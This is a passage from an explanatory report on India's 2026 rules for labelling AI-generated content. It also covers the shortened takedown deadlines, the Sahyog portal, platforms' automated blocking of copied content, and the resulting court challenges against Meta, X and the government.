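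Nishith Desai Associates expect cautious platforms to label too much, until users stop paying attention to the labels. Wrongly applied labels can also discredit genuine content. If a platform puts an AI label on a real recording of a politician taking a bribe, the politician can cite the label as evidence that the recording is fake. WITNESS notes that the rules give users no process for challenging such a mistake.

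### After publication

If everything has worked, viewers see a prominent label with the advert. The tool may have printed one on the picture itself, and the platform may add another in its app. If someone downloads the advert and forwards it through a messaging service, the forwarded copy won't include a label that exists only in the platform's app.

Rule 3(3)(b) bars services from enabling anyone to change, hide or remove the label, metadata or identifier. The FAQ gives "remove watermark" and "export without metadata" as examples of banned features. The ban applies to services, so it does not directly cover a user who crops the label out with separate software. It is unclear whether a platform breaks the rule when its own compression strips the metadata. The FAQ's examples concern features that a service offers, but routinely deleting identifiers defeats the rule's purpose equally.

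AMCHAM India asked MeitY to clarify what platforms must do about SGI that was already online when the rules took effect. The declaration and check under Rule 4(1A) come before publication, so they do not seem to apply to earlier uploads. Rule 3(3) is less clear about when its general labelling duty begins.

### The proposal for a continuous label

The final rules, like the draft, set no minimum time for a visual label to stay on screen. ThePrint's *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline* (2026) reports that on 21 April 2026 MeitY proposed replacing "prominent visibility in the visual display" with a requirement that the label be continuously and clearly visible "throughout the duration of the content". The shop's label would then have to stay on screen for all 30 seconds of its advert, and showing it only in the opening seconds would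 no longer be enough.

Changing from an opening notice to a label on every frame would help because people often start watching partway through a video or share a short extract from it. The label would still be visible in both cases, but it would not help against cropping or tools that add no label.

The proposed wording is less clear for mixed content. If a 20-minute documentary contains ten seconds of AI-generated footage, "the content" could mean the whole film or only those ten seconds. ThePrint interprets the wording as requiring the label for as long as the AI-generated content runs. This reading is more sensible, since a label on the other 19 minutes and 50 seconds would mislead viewers about genuine footage. The wording concerns visible labels, so it appears to leave the audio disclosure unchanged.

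ThePrint expected the change to affect short-video platforms, broadcasters that use AI-generated visuals, and political advertisers. Indian Infrastructure's *MeitY proposes stricter disclosure rules for AI generated content* (2026) says it would apply to all users of social media platforms and AI tools, not only to digital news publishers.

MeitY added the proposal to a package of amendments it had published on 30 March, and moved the comment deadline from 29 April to 7 May so that people could respond to the addition. Little of what they said is public. The ministry promised in the notice that opened the consultation, *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026), not to disclose submissions to anyone at any stage. The criticism that ThePrint reports was about another part of the package, which would make safe harbour conditional on compliance with MeitY's written advisories, directions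 and guidelines.

If that other part of the draft became law, MeitY might be able to specify a label's size or position in a guideline, without amending the rules again. Such instructions would have to be consistent with the Act and the rules, but a guideline on what "prominent" means could probably meet that condition.

Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (22 August 2026) cited an official as saying that MeitY might notify the provision on advisories and guidelines separately, which suggests that the package was still pending then. MeitY does not appear to have notified the continuous label by early December 2026, so the February standard of a prominent label remains in force.

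## Takedown deadlines and automated blocking of copies

The 2026 amendment shortened four deadlines for content that has to come down and required large platforms to block copies automatically. Neither change is limited to SGI, unlike the label and metadata requirements, which apply to SGI that may stay online. The blocking requirement has already brought Meta and the government before the Delhi High Court.

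### The four deadlines

MeitY's FAQ and a summary by the law firm Khaitan & Co, *Meity Notifies The IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026), give the same deadlines, both old and new.

| What starts the clock | Rule | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court order, or a reasoned intimation from an authorised official | 3(1)(d) | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, a sexual act, impersonation or morphed images | 3(2)(b) | 24 hours | 2 hours |
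| A complaint seeking removal of certain content that Rule 3(1)(b) tells users not to post | Proviso to 3(2)(a)(i) | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other user grievance | 3(2)(a)(i) | 15 days | 7 days |

If a platform receives an intimation about a Marathi video at 10 p.m. on a Monday, it must disable the video by 1 a.m. on Tuesday. Under the old limit, it would have had until 10 a.m. on Wednesday, with a full working day in between. In three hours at night, its staff must find the video, check that the official had the authority to act, find someone who understands Marathi, and decide whether to comply or risk the company's safe harbour. The FAQ's example uses daytime hours, with an intimation at 11 a.m. and a deadline of 2 p.m., but it mentions no exception for nights or holidays.

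The two-hour deadline starts when the person shown, or someone acting for them, complains, and it needs no order from a court or official. This makes sense for intimate images, because victims should not have to go to a judge first. It is riskier for impersonation, because a politician who dislikes a realistic satirical clip can call it impersonation, and the platform then has two hours to decide whether he is right.

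All four limits apply whether or not anyone used AI. For example, a typed post that a court finds defamatory is not SGI, but the platform still has three hours to remove it. State broadcaster News On AIR's *Govt sets 3-Hour deadline for social media platforms* (2026) describes the three-hour limit as applying to "AI-generated or deepfake content", which is too narrow. An explainer from The Hindu, reposted as LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026), correctly says the limits tightened for all content.

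The three-hour limit has applied to platforms since 20 February 2026, but some news reports of 6 and 7 August called it a new proposal. They were based on a misreading of a reply that the minister Jitin Prasada gave in Parliament. According to the news agency IANS, he was describing an existing duty.

### What the draft left out

MeitY's October 2025 draft did not propose changing any deadlines, so the ministry never consulted on these limits. The draft mentioned Rule 4(4), which covers automated detection, only to clarify that "information" in that rule included SGI.

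The Internet Freedom Foundation's statement, published by NewsClick, makes two errors about these deadlines. It refers to a 36-hour limit "in the draft", but that limit was already in force. It also applies the two-hour limit to orders of the committee that hears users' appeals, whereas the FAQ applies it to complaints about nudity, impersonation and similar matters. These errors do not affect the foundation's main objection, which is that the deadlines are too short.

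### The argument over speed

The government made its fullest case for speed in a deepfake lawsuit before the Gujarat High Court. The court's interim order of 10 April, *Vikas Vijay Nair Versus State Of Gujarat & Others* (2026), summarises sworn statements from the state government and the central Ministry of Home Affairs. The state complained that platforms ask for information the police have already supplied, or reply that they cannot find a link even though it still works. The Home Ministry argued that deepfakes and networks of automated accounts spread unlawful content fast enough to endanger public order, individual rights and financial security.

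The ministry also gave figures for one platform that had not fully joined the government's takedown portal. Since 2024, the company had received 94 intimations covering 1,160 links. It formally responded to 13 intimations and reported disabling 864 links, about three-quarters of the total. This is evidence of poor communication and incomplete compliance, but weak evidence for a shorter deadline. A company that ignores a 36-hour limit can also ignore a three-hour one, and the order does not include removal times.

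A better argument for fast takedowns is that some fakes do most of their damage within a day, such as footage of an invented riot or an intimate deepfake that the victim's colleagues are already forwarding. If a fake video of a candidate were posted the evening before polling, a platform with 36 hours to remove it could lawfully leave it up until the vote was over.

The Internet Freedom Foundation replied that such short limits "eliminate any meaningful human review" and push platforms to remove too much content automatically. It called the result a prior restraint incompatible with Article 19(1)(a), the constitutional guarantee of free speech. It added that the person whose content is removed often receives neither a copy of the notice nor a hearing.

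Capacity is part of the problem for companies. Khaitan & Co advised them to strengthen their staffing and tools, including automation and real-time monitoring, and noted that the shorter limits bind all intermediaries. A small Indian web host probably can't keep lawyers and moderators on duty at night, as a large social network can, so its cheapest way to comply is to remove whatever an intimation lists. The limit also adds to the concern of the American Chamber of Commerce in India that platforms may lack the legal expertise for such judgments.

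One answer to the critics is that platforms have little to judge, because a court or senior official has already judged the content. This depends on officials following the safeguards added to Rule 3(1)(d) in October 2025, and on platforms having time to check that they did. Digital India, a government site, says the safeguards are meant to make removal "transparent, proportionate and accountable". *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* (Singh, 2026) reports that the journalist Sachin Gupta received two takedown notices from X that, he said, came from police inspectors, who rank far below the Deputy Inspector General whom the rule requires. Gupta said senior officers in both districts knew nothing of the notices. Someone above district level may still have authorised them, but a platform could hardly establish that before the deadline.

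The three-hour limit is therefore easiest to defend for content that is clearly unlawful and does harm quickly, and hardest for political speech, where legality often depends on context. MeitY could have set different limits for these two kinds of content, but it set a separate limit only for intimate images and applied the three-hour limit to everything else that an official flags.

### How Sahyog carries the notices

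Officials send intimations through Sahyog, a portal that has operated since October 2024. According to SFLC.in's *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement*, the Home Ministry launched it after a Delhi High Court order in a 2024 case, to let central and state ministries and local police issue takedown notices under section 79(3)(b) faster.

Before the Sahyog portal put agencies and companies on one system, each agency had to find the right contact at each company. Some companies have connected their own software to the portal, so notices arrive directly in their internal queues and officials can track them. The Home Ministry told the Gujarat High Court that 524 intermediaries had joined by April 2026 and that full integration was essential for meeting the three-hour limit.

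Sahyog also carries requests for information about users and distributes digital fingerprints of known child abuse material. The ministry's figure of more than 16,000 police stations refers to requests for data, not to takedown orders, which still require an authorised officer. The list of authorised officers keeps changing. In May 2026 the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2026) issued its own designation of who may send notices under section 79(3)(b) and Rule 3(1)(d).

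### From "endeavour to deploy" to "deploy"

A takedown notice lists particular links, but people may already have posted the same video hundreds of times. Since 2021, Rule 4(4) has covered copies that are "exactly identical" in content to something the platform has already removed under Rule 3(1)(d), as well as depictions of rape and child sexual abuse. Until February 2026, large platforms only had to "endeavour to deploy" technology to find such material. They must now "deploy" appropriate technical measures, which Khaitan & Co read as a shift from best efforts to strict compliance.

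To find copies, a platform typically computes a fingerprint of the removed file and compares it with those of new and existing posts. One kind of fingerprint changes completely if a single bit of the file changes, so it almost never flags the wrong file but misses any copy that someone has recompressed or trimmed. Another kind summarises how an image looks or a recording sounds, so it survives compression but can also match files that are merely similar. The platform has to decide how close a match must be. The phrase "exactly identical in content" seems to require a very strict setting, though it leaves open whether "content" means the file or what a viewer sees.

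Blocking an exact copy can still be legally wrong. If a court orders the removal of a fake speech and a fact-checker then posts the same clip to explain how it was faked, a tool that compares only footage would block both. Automated matching also multiplies mistakes, because one wrongly issued intimation can remove thousands of posts that no official has looked at.

Rule 4(4) includes safeguards for automated blocking. A platform's measures must be proportionate, taking into account free speech and users' privacy. People must oversee the tools and review them periodically for accuracy, fairness, bias and their effects on privacy and security. Anyone who tries to open blocked material must see a notice explaining that the platform identified it under this rule. But the rule sets no maximum error rate and does not require platforms to publish their reviews or to show the original order to the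 person who posted the content. Without the order, that person cannot tell whether the match was correct.

The rule also leaves a gap for victims of deepfakes. The duty to block identical copies applies to content removed under Rule 3(1)(d), which requires an order or an intimation. If a woman gets an intimate deepfake removed within two hours by complaining to the platform, the removal falls under Rule 3(2)(b), so this part of Rule 4(4) does not cover the copies. The platform has a separate duty to keep prohibited SGI off its service, and may use the same software to do it, but she would need an official or a judge to act under Rule 3(1)(d) before the duty to block identical copies applied.

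### Meta's 5.44 million restrictions

Meta restricted 5.44 million pieces of content in India under local law in the first half of 2026, more than 130 times the 41,357 it restricted in the previous six months, according to *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026). The new Rule 4(4) applied for about 131 days of that half-year. If nearly all the restrictions came in that time, Meta blocked roughly as many items each day as in the whole of the previous six months.

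Restrictions were already rising before the rule changed. Singh reports nearly three times as many in the second half of 2025 as in the same period a year earlier. The increase after the change was much larger.

Meta attributes the jump to automated detection of "100% identical copies" and denies that it reflects more formal government orders. It calls the work an "unprecedented" technical effort that it is still refining. The timing of the increase supports this explanation, as does its size, because officials are unlikely to have written millions of notices. Only Indonesia had more restrictions than India, and the two countries together accounted for about 96 per cent of the 27.1 million local-law restrictions that Meta applied worldwide in that half-year.

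According to government figures, agencies sent platforms notices covering roughly 298,000 URLs between March and July 2026, or about 60,000 a month. State authorities sent 82 per cent of them. Each URL probably gets little attention in the required monthly review, although many senior officers share the work and one notice can list many URLs.

The ratio of Meta's total to the number of URLs, about 18, is a poor estimate of removals per notice because the URLs went to many platforms, the periods overlap only from March to June, and Meta's total includes restrictions under any local law.

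Neither figure shows how many of the items were deepfakes, because a copied text post counts the same as a fabricated video. The figures also don't show how many items Meta blocked wrongly, and nobody has published that error rate. If it were one per cent, Meta would have wrongly blocked 54,400 items, more than all of its local-law restrictions in India in the second half of 2025. To estimate the real rate, someone outside Meta would need a random sample of blocked posts, along with the removed items they supposedly matched.

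### LiveLaw and the Youth Congress in the Delhi High Court

Two petitions in Delhi allege errors in the automated matching of copies. The legal news site LiveLaw (2026) wants two Instagram reels about Supreme Court proceedings restored, and challenges mandatory automated blocking under the IT Rules. The court issued notice on 19 November 2026, asking the other side to respond, but has not yet found anything unlawful.

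Manu Jain, national secretary of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party, filed the second petition on 25 November against Meta, MeitY and the Home Ministry. *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name* (Jha, 2026) lists the posts at issue, including a wedding invitation to the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, birthday wishes between party workers, tributes to a former prime minister, and material about Gandhi's lecture at the University of Chicago. Between 29 September and 23 November, party members received notices that Meta had made such posts "unavailable in India" through an automated system that the IT Rules required.

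Jain argues that Meta has set its system to treat Gandhi's name and photograph as keywords, since the posts have nothing else in common. He objects that Meta gave no prior notice, reasons or hearing, and disclosed no order behind any of the blocks. Thapliyal (2026) reports in *Indian Youth Congress Moves Delhi High Court Against Alleged Blocking* that his petition also challenges the constitutional validity of Rule 4(4).

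The keyword theory is the weaker part of his case. The Youth Congress posts about Gandhi constantly, so almost any set of its blocked posts would feature him, and a true keyword filter should have blocked far more of those posts. Party graphics may instead reuse the same few portraits, and Meta's system may have matched one from a post it had removed earlier. That would still be a serious fault, because a wedding invitation that shares a photograph with an unlawful post is not "exactly identical" to it. Meta restored the Chicago post on the day it was blocked, which suggests it recognised at least one mistake.

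The complaint about secrecy is stronger. Without access to the original order, Jain cannot show that his post differs from the one an official found unlawful, and nobody outside Meta and the government can check the claim that the posts are identical.

Meta opposed the petition on 3 December. Its counsel, Arvind Datar, argued that the Youth Congress had not used the grievance procedure in the IT Rules and that the dispute over the rule was between the petitioner and the central government (Biswas, 2026, *Meta opposes IYC plea in Delhi HC*). *Youth Congress should approach grievance officer over Rahul Gandhi-related posts* (Hindustan Times, 2026) also reports the first argument. That argument has some force for individual posts, because a grievance officer could restore a post within days. But the officer cannot strike down Rule 4(4), and Indian courts often hear a challenge to a law's validity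 even if the petitioner has not tried every other remedy. The court adjourned the case to 18 January 2027 because Jain's arguing counsel was unavailable.

The central government does not appear to have publicly answered either petition on the merits by early December, but its general position is clear from other statements. MeitY's FAQ calls the new duty in Rule 4(4) "mandatory and proportionate", and in Gujarat the Home Ministry listed the removal of identical content among the duties that platforms were neglecting. Meta defends its system as required by law but leaves the government to defend the law itself.

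A separate Delhi decision may complicate both cases. In October, Justice Amit Mahajan held that a user cannot bring a writ petition, which is used to enforce constitutional rights, to make Meta restore an Instagram account, because Instagram does not perform a public function. The user has to bring an ordinary civil suit instead (Jha, 2026, *Instagram account block by Meta has to be challenged*). LiveLaw and Jain can answer that Meta acted under a government rule and that they are also challenging the rule. This should keep the constitutional question before the court, but it may not be enough to get an order making Meta restore particular posts.

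### Gujarat, X and other courts

In the Gujarat case, Vikas Vijay Nair made the opposite complaint, arguing in a public interest suit that Indian law was too weak to control deepfakes. The Home Ministry replied that the law was adequate but platforms were not following it. The court took up the issue of compliance, asked five platforms to respond, and directed them in the meantime to join Sahyog and comply strictly with the takedown deadlines. The state government had asked for further measures, including rules requiring platforms to take down deepfakes on demand even when the deepfakes are labelled "AI Generated".

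X asked the Gujarat High Court on 14 August to modify the direction to join the Sahyog portal, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026). The company had been fighting the portal since March 2025, when it filed *X v. Union of India Writ Petition 7405 of 2025* (X Corp, 2025) in the Karnataka High Court, with blocking orders from the Ministry of Railways among its exhibits. X argued that section 79(3)(b) only sets out when a platform loses safe harbour, and that using it to order removals creates an illegal parallel to section 69A, contrary to *Shreya Singhal* (Agrawal, 2025, *X approaches HC over Centre using IT Act to block content*). The Karnataka court rejected the petition in September 2025, and X said it would appeal. The government now cites the judgment as approval of Sahyog.

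Users have brought the same dispute to the Bombay High Court. The comedian Kunal Kamra and the senior advocate Haresh Jagtiani want the court to declare that Sahyog and the amended Rule 3(1)(d) exceed the IT Act, according to Supreme Today's *Regulation of Online Content and Intermediary Liability*. Kamra stresses that the portal allows blocking without notifying the user, and Jagtiani adds that it interferes with his freedom to practise his profession.

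Some courts have helped individual users without deciding whether the rules are valid. On 19 November the Karnataka High Court ordered the immediate restoration of a restaurant owner's Instagram account that Meta had allegedly blocked on police instructions, as LiveLaw's *Karnataka High Court Directs Restoration Of Restaurant's Instagram Account* (2026) reports. On 5 December the Bombay High Court barred Meta from deleting or suspending the World Hindu Congress's account, according to Joshi's *Bombay High Court restrains Meta from deleting Instagram handle* (2026). Meta had allegedly restricted the account's reels inviting people to a conference. It is unclear whether automated matching under Rule 4(4) caused the restrictions in either case.
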